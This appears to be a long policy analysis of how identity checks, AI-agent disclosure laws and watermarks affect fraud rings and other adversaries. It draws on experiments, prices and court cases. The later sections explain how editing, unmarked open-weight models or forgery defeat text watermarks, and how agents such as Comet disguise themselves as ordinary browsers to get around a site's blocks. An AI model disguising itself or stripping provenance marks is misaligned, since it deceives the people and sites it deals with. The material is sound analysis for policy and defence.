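Firms in tax havens checked identity more strictly than firms in rich countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get an anonymous company, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. US firms seldom replied, but more than 40% of those that did required no identification. In several countries that regulate these firms, they almost always asked for documents. So the check can work where somebody inspects the firms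 and can punish them, but the ring can get a company from another country.

A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, even though governments had introduced stricter rules in the meantime. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a new list of firms, so these changes may not mean that the industry got worse.

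Many of the new rules created public registers of company owners. Owners had to declare themselves but did not have to provide proof. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Honest owners gave up some privacy to a system that accepted false details from dishonest ones.

### Do banks notice suspicious customers?

In a further experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up 12 real companies and used them to request accounts from about 12,000 banks and other financial firms. They varied how suspicious each company looked through its country of registration and the wording of the email. In the 2021 draft, this made almost no difference to whether banks offered an account. The prospect of more business also made almost no difference, although the companies' claimed turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. The published version, *Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson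 and Sharman, 2025), reports that banks did respond to warning signs connected with a customer's country, but the effects were small.

The researchers think that banks follow standard scripts for applications, which leave junior staff little room to judge each customer. If so, suspicious and honest companies have to produce much the same paperwork. The paperwork then fails Spence's condition that a useful signal must be harder for the dishonest to produce than for the honest. The process may even favour the ring, which can prepare the same documents many times and get better at it.

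These experiments measured how banks and company-formation firms responded to enquiries. A bank might still have refused a customer once the documents arrived, or closed the account later. But David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, also criticized what banks do in practice, saying in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of them had "a 100% failure rate" and often became a box-ticking exercise.

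### How much criminal money do the rules catch?

Pol (2020) estimated in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. The calculation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), divides the roughly $3 billion that authorities intercept each year by the estimated $3 trillion that criminals generate. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what authorities intercept.

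Pol warns that the data are too poor for the findings to be definitive, but better data on criminal income would be unlikely to change the result much. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives the usual estimate that illicit finance is 2–5% of the world economy. In 2020 that would have been about $1.7 trillion to $4.3 trillion, which puts the intercepted share between 0.07% and 0.18%. A United Nations estimate of the share from 2011, reported by the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, was 0.2%.

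A better objection is that seizures don't measure deterrence. If a bank turns the ring away, there is no money to seize, so a perfect check would score zero on Pol's measure. An earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?*, used the share of criminal funds seized but called it only an ["interim proxy"](*Uncomfortable truths?*) for effectiveness.

The rules could also hurt criminals by making laundering more expensive. If all $3 trillion had to be laundered and the rules raised the cost by one percentage point, criminals would lose $30 billion a year. That is ten times what the authorities intercept, and seizure figures would not include it. But nobody has shown that the rules have this effect. El Khoury concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed money laundering, which has kept pace with the world economy. However, a fall of a fifth could easily go unnoticed in an estimate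 as wide as 2–5%.

The $300 billion also leaves out what lawful customers lose when banks refuse them or close their accounts. A bank can be fined billions of dollars for serving launderers but loses only one customer's business when it turns away an honest shopkeeper, so it has good reason to refuse anyone who looks doubtful. In *Global Shell Games*, firms replied to 55% of the basic emails but only 46% of those from consultants in countries known for corruption. An honest consultant from Uzbekistan would presumably also have received fewer replies. There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of the lawful customers whom banks refuse or drop, so their losses are hard to estimate.

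### Compulsory SIM registration

Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, usually to help the police or protect national security. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* says there is no empirical evidence that this requirement directly reduces crime. GSMA represents phone operators and opposes compulsory registration, but *Missed connections*, a law journal article, also found that governments had offered no such evidence. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to Statewatch's *UK*, an official assessment had found that the policy did not help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was meant to address.

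Identity checks might have only a small effect on crime, because a casual adversary who needs one SIM card can ask a friend to buy it, or buy one already registered to a stranger. A small effect would be hard to detect, since crime rates change for many other reasons.

Honest people also use SIM cards registered to others, often because they have no choice. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) reports interviews with users in Kenya and Tanzania. Most supported registration, partly because they thought it would help identify fraudsters. But a few said it could push people into using somebody else's SIM card, which puts both the user and the registered owner at risk. One participant had lost their ID and couldn't use a photocopy to get a card. Privacy International's *SIM Card Registration* adds that the poorest people and undocumented migrants may be unable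 to register at all. Where people bank by phone, those who can't register could lose access to banking too.

### What a fake account costs

Commercial adversaries who run thousands of fake accounts can't rely on friends for SIM cards, so they usually buy phone verifications. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices for more than 500 platforms. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, chose a few of the larger ones with open data, and weighted each price by the number of verifications on sale.

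These prices directly measure adversary cost. They have to cover SIM cards, equipment, failed attempts and the seller's profit. An adversary who can do the same work for less won't buy, so the price is roughly the most anyone needs to pay. The number of fake accounts a platform blocks is less informative, because it doesn't show what the successful ones cost.

Prices vary widely between countries. In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge. The hypothetical ring that makes $0.0015 per message would recover the price of a British account after 67 messages, but would need almost 3,300 messages to recover the price of a Japanese one.

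The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, but a comparison between countries can't easily separate the two. Russia also requires identification for SIM cards, yet it had the lowest of these five prices, so a registration law alone doesn't make fake accounts expensive. Whether shops enforce the law and the price of a new card probably matter more.

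Russia's recent ban on registering accounts for others offers a better test because it is a change within one country. By September 2025, sellers had suspended verifications that used Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. The ban should therefore do more against WhatsApp accounts that have to look Russian than against fake Facebook accounts.

The listed prices can also understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%. If a verification costs $0.26 and the seller gives no refunds, a working account costs $1.24 from the first seller and less than $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms block many virtual numbers but can't easily tell a seller's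 physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. The index is also a poor guide to states' costs, since states often have their own infrastructure.

### Limiting how many accounts share a number

Older prices for Google accounts show that a phone check can work, and also how sellers adapt to it. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, reports that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones. Prices then fell by 30–40% while sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers, and recovered after Google penalized registrations that used the most abused providers of these numbers.

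Sellers can also use one number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) modelled the savings with Google prices from 2013 and 2014. An honest person who needs one account pays $0.14 for a code. An adversary can instead buy a SIM card for up to $0.42 and use it for five accounts, at about $0.08 each. The table shows how four changes would affect the cost of 60 fake accounts and of one honest account, assuming the adversary always switches to the cheapest option.

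| Change | Added cost for 60 fake accounts | Added cost for one honest account |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost $0.01 more | $0 | $0.01 |
| SIM cards cost $0.01 more | $0.12 | $0 |
| Other costs per account rise by $0.01 | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 |

The limit of three accounts raises the adversary's total cost by more than 60%, from $5.38 to $8.74. Making codes more expensive hurts only the honest person, because the adversary doesn't buy them. A limit also inconveniences some honest people, such as a family that shares one phone, and the model leaves this out. The prices are old too, and the best limit depends on them. But the general point should still hold for AI agents. If one verified operator can register any number of agents, the price of verification is a poor guide to the cost of each agent.

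### AI-made documents and leaked identities

AI makes it easier to fake the evidence that identity checks rely on. *AI-driven disinformation*, a 2025 policy paper, reports that digital identity forgeries increased fivefold in two years, and links this to AI tools that can produce convincing faces and voices. Some of the increase may come from better detection or from more checks being done online. The paper also cites a Federal Reserve figure of $35 billion in losses in 2023 from synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals create a fictitious person, often by combining real and invented details. It doesn't say how much of this fraud involved AI.

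Checks that accept a picture of a document are probably the most vulnerable. In the 2020–21 round of the shell company experiment, about three in five replies that asked for identification did not ask for a certified copy. An AI-made passport scan might satisfy many of these firms. A bank that compares the details with government records or meets the customer should be harder to fool.

However, a criminal who has a real person's details may pass a check against official records, and identity checks create large collections of such details. In 2022 a hacker known as Bjorka posted what appeared to be 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, nearly five for every inhabitant, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. They included national identity numbers and phone numbers. The people in those records had obeyed the law, and some of them could now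 find accounts opened in their names. That risk may remain even after they change their phone numbers, because they cannot change their dates of birth.

### What happens after the account opens

British phone rules now combine checks at the start with limits on what customers can do later. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers* requires operators to check new business senders, review their activity and promptly investigate reports of fraud. Operators must also limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. If a $1 card can send 10,000 messages, it adds $0.0001 to the cost of each. A limit of 500 messages, which most people would never notice, raises that to $0.002, enough to make the hypothetical ring lose money.

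The government is also banning SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards and let criminals send mass texts or verify fake accounts. Comms Council UK's *UK bans the possession of Sim Farms* (2025) reported that the ban would start six months after the Crime and Policing Bill passed. The bill passed in 2026. Criminals could ignore the ban, but operators can help the police find the equipment. In one trial, intelligence from VodafoneThree helped the National Crime Agency locate and disrupt several operations (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*). It's too early to say whether these measures have raised the price of British verifications, but the Cambridge index should be able to show any increase.

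Banks' most useful power is probably to close an account and hold the money in it. This hurt the sellers of counterfeit software, who had passed the banks' initial checks. No experiment has separated the effects of the initial check, later monitoring and closure, but a simple example shows how they depend on each other.

Suppose the ring pays $300 for a bank account in someone else's name and earns $100 a day from it. If the bank never looks at the account again, the ring makes a profit from the fourth day on. If the bank closes the account after two days, the ring loses $100. But if AI-made documents reduce the price of an account to $50, the ring makes $150 in those two days and can buy another. Closing accounts does the most to make the ring unprofitable, but only if the bank notices quickly and the identity check at opening keeps replacements expensive.

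Closing accounts faster would also cut off more honest customers. Suppose one in 1,000 customers is a launderer, and a monitoring system flags 90% of launderers and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 customers, it would flag 90 launderers and 999 honest people. A bank that closed every flagged account would drop about 11 honest customers for each launderer. It could instead delay the suspicious payment and ask the customer about it, so that honest customers could explain before they lost their accounts.

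## Whom does a duty to disclose an AI agent reach?

A duty to disclose an AI agent mainly reaches companies with a reputation and money to lose. It relies on whoever deploys the agent telling the truth even when that may reduce sales, and on someone else noticing when they don't. Many well-known companies don't clearly identify their agents today, and fraud rings have even less reason to do so.

### What the laws require

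The main laws and proposals differ in whom they bind and what they count as a breach.

| Rule | Who must act | When the duty applies | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot online | They intend to deceive someone in order to win a sale or a vote | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under unfair competition law | In force since July 2019 |
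| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The company that supplies the AI system | The system deals directly with people, and it isn't obvious that it is an AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| FCC proposal | The caller | The call is AI-generated | Existing robocall fines | Proposed in August 2024, not adopted by May 2026 |
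| QUIET Act (H.R. 1027) | The caller or texter | A robocall or automated text uses AI to imitate a human | Existing fines, doubled for fraudulent impersonation | In a House committee since February 2025 |

California's law prohibits a bot only if its operator intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. A bot that calls itself "Emma" and truthfully describes a decent product may therefore be legal. The law covers automated accounts on websites and apps, so it probably doesn't apply to a fraud ring that phones pensioners. There seem to have been few cases under it, if any.

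Article 50(1) applies regardless of intent. Suppliers must design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. Systems that the law authorizes to detect or investigate crimes are exempt. The duty protects people, so an agent that only clicks through a website probably doesn't have to be disclosed to the site's owner.

In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. The disclosure duty still took effect in August 2026. Nair (2026), in *Five Weeks, Zero Agent Enforcement*, reports no fines or other enforcement in the first five weeks. The article appears to be machine-written, so it is weak evidence, but a fine that early would have been surprising anyway.

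The EU rule requires suppliers to build the disclosure in, so it might reach a casual adversary who rents a ready-made phone agent. That person would have to disable the disclosure or find a supplier who ignores the law. A ring that builds its own agent from an open-weight model can leave the disclosure out. If that takes an extra $100 of work and the ring makes a million calls, it adds a hundredth of a cent per call.

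In the United States, most artificial-voice calls to mobile phones already require consent, and the message must identify the caller at the start. In August 2024 the FCC asked for comments on requiring callers to disclose their use of AI as well. The QUIET Act would write a similar duty into law. According to Congress Docket's *QUIET Act* (2025), the House bill went to committee the day after its introduction and has not advanced since. Two senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025.

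Senator Curtis's office justifies the bill in its summary, *QUIET Act* (2025), by citing criminals who steal billions of dollars a year through robocalls and fraudulent texts. These are the callers least likely to announce that they are using AI. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *QUIET Act* (2025), counts any call that uses an artificial voice as a robocall, even if a person dials it by hand. It would therefore probably cover a scammer who phones a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice, but that scammer would have to break the disclosure rule for the scam to work.

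It isn't entirely clear how current law treats such a call. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) classifies it as a robocall only if the scammer uses an autodialer. The FCC says the existing restrictions cover artificial voices with or without an autodialer.

Doubling the fines would do little about callers who don't pay them. In 2024 a company that had helped carry billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the government suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

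Callers who mean to obey the rules have to ask for changes, while Steve Kramer, who was behind the fake Biden call, went ahead without permission. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a political advocacy group, petitioned the FCC to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without prior consent, including calls with AI-generated voices. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warns that this could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

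### How well-known agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents generally leave disclosure to those businesses.

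Agents can also identify themselves to websites. A browser normally sends each site a user-agent string, a short text that names the software. The developers of seven agents published stable strings and internet addresses that sites could use to recognize the agents. Six agents used strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which makes their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

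These figures are based on documents. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice. But these developers are mostly established companies that regulators could easily find. If so many of them leave their practice unclear, voluntary disclosure isn't a reliable way to tell which developers are honest.

Website owners have a similar problem with robots.txt, a file that states which automated visits a site permits. The file can't stop visitors that ignore it. Six of the 30 agents' developers said their crawlers, which collect pages automatically, respect it. Sixteen gave no clear statement about robots.txt or other web conduct. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

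Measurements suggest that many crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions on a university's websites and observed 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots complied less often when the instructions were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Knowing which bot is visiting therefore helps a site only if the site can do something about that bot.

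Some developers argue that robots.txt shouldn't apply to agents acting for a user, because a person who asks an agent to read one page is doing something different from a company that copies a million. This is a reasonable argument for different rules, but not for making the agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome and refusing repeated requests to identify it. Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025 and says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

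Perplexity defended the assistant's behaviour in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), arguing that a user's assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it acts with the user's permission and rights. Amazon sued Perplexity that November.

Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon says that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to deal with them. It had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet, so if Comet had identified itself as an agent, it would probably have lost access to the shop. Advertisers don't pay to show ads to software, and Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

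In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay off Amazon's site, but an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The appeals court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws. The court left this ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

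The ruling does not give agents a general right to hide. Cooley notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer contacts the site directly, might be treated differently, and that claims under contract or tort law remain open. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote in the ruling that says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could close those users' accounts, but they are its customers and it would lose their business.

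### What honesty costs

The best-known measurement of how much disclosure reduces sales comes from a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). A financial company's chatbots and human staff phoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script.

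That result may overstate the effect of disclosure today, because the effect was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have now. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with about 70,000 job applicants, 78% of those offered a choice picked an AI interviewer over a human one. But someone who wants a job has a reason to stay on the line, unlike someone who gets an unexpected sales call.

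Disclosure can also reduce trust when no sale is involved. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less. For example, students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor admitted to using AI for grading. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. Keeping quiet is therefore tempting only for people who are unlikely to be found out.

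Suppose an online shop's AI agent has 1,000 sales chats without disclosing that it is an AI, and makes 100 sales at a profit of $50 each. If disclosure cut sales by 80%, the shop would lose $4,000 in profit. If the law allowed a $2,500 fine for each chat without disclosure, the shop would risk $2.5 million in fines. Disclosure would then be more profitable on average if the chance of paying those fines were more than one in 625.

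Even light enforcement could therefore lead established shops to disclose their AI agents. It would also protect honest shops, which otherwise lose sales to competitors that don't disclose. A fine wouldn't deter a fraud ring that is hard to find and has no assets to seize. The ring would also lose more than a shop by complying, since a pensioner who hears that her "bank clerk" is a machine may well hang up.

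### Is it easier to prove than fraud?

A disclosure rule could still help catch criminals who ignore it. To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that somebody lied to get something of value, and they often need a victim to come forward. To prove a breach of the QUIET Act, they would mainly need a recording of the call and evidence that the voice was artificial. Investigators could collect recordings on decoy phone lines before anybody lost money.

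California's law loses most of this advantage because prosecutors must also prove intent to deceive people about the message's content, which is much of what a fraud case requires. A rule without an intent requirement, such as Article 50(1), is easier to enforce but also applies to companies that break it by honest mistake.

For phone calls, US authorities already have offences that are easier to prove than fraud. A fraud ring typically calls without consent and doesn't truthfully say who is calling, and it may also fake its number. The FCC fined Kramer over the false caller ID without needing an AI disclosure rule. It has more trouble finding callers and collecting fines, and a new offence wouldn't help with either.

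The new offence would matter more for a caller who obeys the other rules. A telemarketer might have valid consent, a real number and a registered company, yet let customers believe its AI agent is a person. Such a company is easy to fine. It might mislead people without committing fraud, so a disclosure duty could stop behaviour that other laws allow. The duty could make a bigger difference online, where there is no general equivalent of the rules on consent and caller ID.

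Somebody would still have to prove that the caller was an AI. The signatures that phone carriers attach to calls can't show this, and listening gets less reliable as artificial voices improve. Records from the company that supplied the voice would be better evidence, but a ring that runs its own model has no supplier to keep them.

### Removing agents that keep quiet

A platform can remove an undeclared agent without finding its operator or proving any other deception. This gives a disclosure rule some force against commercial adversaries, who have to buy a new account after each removal. Accounts are cheap, so the platform has to remove them quickly to make the expense significant.

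Platforms can remove undeclared agents under their own terms, as many already do with fake accounts. A disclosure law mainly helps them defend a removal if a user challenges it. California's law doesn't require platforms to look for bots, so it has little effect on a platform that would rather keep the traffic.

Fast removal also requires good detection, because a caller's silence is weak evidence of malice. Suppose 800 of 1,000 callers are honest humans, 150 are honest agents and 50 are malicious agents. If every honest agent discloses, 850 callers remain silent, and 5.9% of them are malicious, compared with 5% of all callers. A silent malicious agent still looks like a human with nothing to disclose. The person answering would learn more from a credential that both humans and honest agents held.

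Amazon's experience suggests how hard detection can be. According to PPC Land, the company said that numerous engineers had spent significant time analysing network traffic and browser data to separate Comet from ordinary customers. Small shops can't afford that, although they could buy bot detection from a specialist. Perplexity is also a known company, with executives Amazon could contact and sue. A ring would ignore Amazon and change its software.

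States and other well-resourced adversaries can avoid some detection by mixing human work with automation. California's definition covers only accounts whose actions are all or nearly all automated, so an operator whose staff write a fair share of the posts may not have to disclose anything. The cost of staff limits the number of accounts, but a state that wants to influence an election may consider it worth the expense.

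## Can watermarks mark the output of people who want to hide it?

Watermarks mostly can't mark the output of people who want to hide it. An adversary can pick a model that adds no watermark, and heavy editing usually defeats the marks that other models add. Watermarks work better on people who take no precautions. A related tool, signed file data, lets honest publishers show where a picture came from.

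### Watermarks, signed data and labels

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as a slight preference for certain words or tiny changes to an image's pixels. People don't notice it, but software with the right key can find it.

Signed provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of which tool made or processed it. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. Many companies, including camera makers, use an open standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI began adding C2PA data to its images in 2024, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the company now also adds a pixel watermark. The C2PA record is easy to lose by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot or changing the file format can strip it.

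People can read a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video, without software. The label works only if someone chooses to add it and no one crops it out.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to leave a pattern in those picks:

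1. The software uses a secret rule and the previous token to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The lists change with every token.
3. The software raises the model's scores for the green tokens a little, and the model picks as usual. If only one token makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus rarely changes the choice.
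4. A detector that knows the rule rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the user's prompt.

The detector then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Somebody who writes without the rule should hit about γT green tokens by luck. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how far the count exceeds what luck would produce.

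Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green and the detector counts 130 green tokens. An unmarked passage would have about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the z-score is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked passage in 90,000 should score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. In their test with a fairly strong bonus, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages.

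Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a 30-token text message scores only 1.6, and about one in twenty unmarked messages would score at least that high. Many scam messages are about that length.

### How SynthID differs

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude. SynthID chooses each word through a small tournament instead of raising the model's scores for some words. Raschka (2026) gives the example "The weather today is cold and", where the model might give "grey" a 50% chance, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. The software draws several candidates at these odds. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a pseudorandom score, and the higher-scoring candidate wins each match. A detector with the key recalculates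 these scores for the words in a text, and they should be higher on average if the text is watermarked.

The tournament doesn't have to change how often the model uses each word. For example, suppose the model would choose "grey" 50% of the time without a watermark. In a tournament with two candidates, both are "grey" 25% of the time, which guarantees a win for "grey". Exactly one is "grey" 50% of the time, and over many different contexts it wins half of those matches, adding another 25%. The total is still 50%. SynthID also has a stronger setting that does change how often words are chosen and makes the watermark easier to detect.

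There is decent evidence that the mark does little harm to prose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google compared user ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public version of SynthID on two open-weight models. The watermark made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's. But the detector did barely better than chance on code, which leaves few free choices and so little room for a pattern.

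OpenAI has its own watermarking method, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as combining random green lists with an approach that, like SynthID's milder setting, leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged.

### Text and actions that carry no mark

Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens, so they can leave the watermark out. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but that hardly matters for writing a phishing email.

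Researchers have tried putting the mark into the model itself. Dao, Wu and colleagues tested one such method, GaussMark, in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026). GaussMark makes small random changes to the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the mark. But an adversary could download a different model, including any released before developers started marking them.

Some closed models also produce unmarked text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI is adding watermarks by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can turn them on. The scam compound insiders who reported using ChatGPT every day were in Southeast Asia, so their text would still have no watermark by default. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit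 the marks to one region.

An agent's actions don't carry a text watermark either, because a watermark needs many choices between equally good options. A payment has one correct amount and one correct account number, a program call has to follow an exact format, and a click on "confirm" offers no such choice. If the fraud ring's agent orders a transfer, the bank has no watermark to look for. According to the European Commission's help desk, as summarized in *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Act's transparency rules cover agents that are meant to interact with people or generate content. An agent that only clicks and pays probably has nothing to mark under those rules.

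### Editing, forgery and false alarms

OpenAI tested textGrain with a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. Rijo reports that it caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but substantially fewer passages about mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports better results for the company's own watermark, which was detected in 91–95% of unedited 256-token passages at a target of one false alarm in 1,000.

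Editing can badly weaken the simple green-list watermark because each token helps decide which tokens count as green in the next position. Changing one token can therefore disturb both that token and the one after it, so 50 scattered changes in a 200-token passage can disturb 100 tokens. If the other 100 are still 65% green and the disturbed ones fall back to 50%, the green count drops from 130 to 115 and the z-score drops from 4.2 to 2.1. An honest editor tidying a draft would have the same effect. Long texts withstand editing better because they start with a higher score.

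Watermarks can also mislead readers about where a text came from. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can work out the hidden rule of some watermarks and then remove or forge the mark. A forged mark could make a genuine leaked letter look like AI output. Ordinary use can cause similar confusion. If somebody asks Claude to translate a letter they wrote, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word.

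False alarms threaten honest writers most. Dao and colleagues point out that the advertised false alarm rate is often an average over all the secret keys a company might have drawn, although the company uses only one. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys would flag 10% of human writing. A university that checked one essay each from 10,000 students who wrote their own work would wrongly accuse 1,000 students instead of the expected 100.

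The designers of SynthID's usual detector set its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, and that threshold can be wrong for other kinds of text. Dao and colleagues found that the detector's false positive rate on Python code exceeded the advertised 1% with every key they tried. In the worst cases, which also included an image watermark tested on screenshots of web pages, the rate was above 40%. They had to rebuild or approximate the companies' detectors, so the real ones may do better or worse.

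For some watermarks, including textGrain, requiring stronger evidence fixes the problem. To keep false alarms to about 1% even with an unlucky key, a detector could flag only texts whose score would arise by chance at most once in 40,000 times. But it would then miss more AI text, especially short or edited text. This fix doesn't work for the SynthID detector, because its threshold comes from a sample.

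### Could a better watermark survive every change?

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper on the theory of watermarking, argues that no watermark can survive a determined adversary. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) relies on four premises:

1. The adversary can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer as the original.
2. The adversary can make small changes that usually keep the quality.
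3. Enough small changes can turn any good answer into any other good answer.
4. The detector rarely flags unmarked text.

If these premises are all true, then after enough changes the text no longer depends on the marked answer it started from. It is effectively a random choice from all the good answers, and by the fourth premise the detector rarely flags such a choice. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it also applies to future methods.

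Critics doubt that the first three premises describe real adversaries. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) tested the argument and found that texts kept traces of their origin after hundreds of changes, and that software for judging quality made many mistakes. The automated attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% once human reviewers had checked the quality. The theorem may still hold in the long run, but these results suggest that this kind of attack is less practical than it sounds.

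Aaronson, who designed an early text watermark at OpenAI in 2022, accepts in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that under plausible assumptions no watermarking method will be completely foolproof. Aaronson hopes that newer watermarks, which work on a text's meaning rather than its exact words, will be a lot harder to remove.

A fraud ring has no reason to try to remove a strong watermark if another model writes equally convincing emails without one. Better watermarks would hinder the ring only if unmarked models were worse, more expensive or hard to get.

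### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The maximum fine for breaking the marking duty is the same as for breaking the Act's disclosure duty (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

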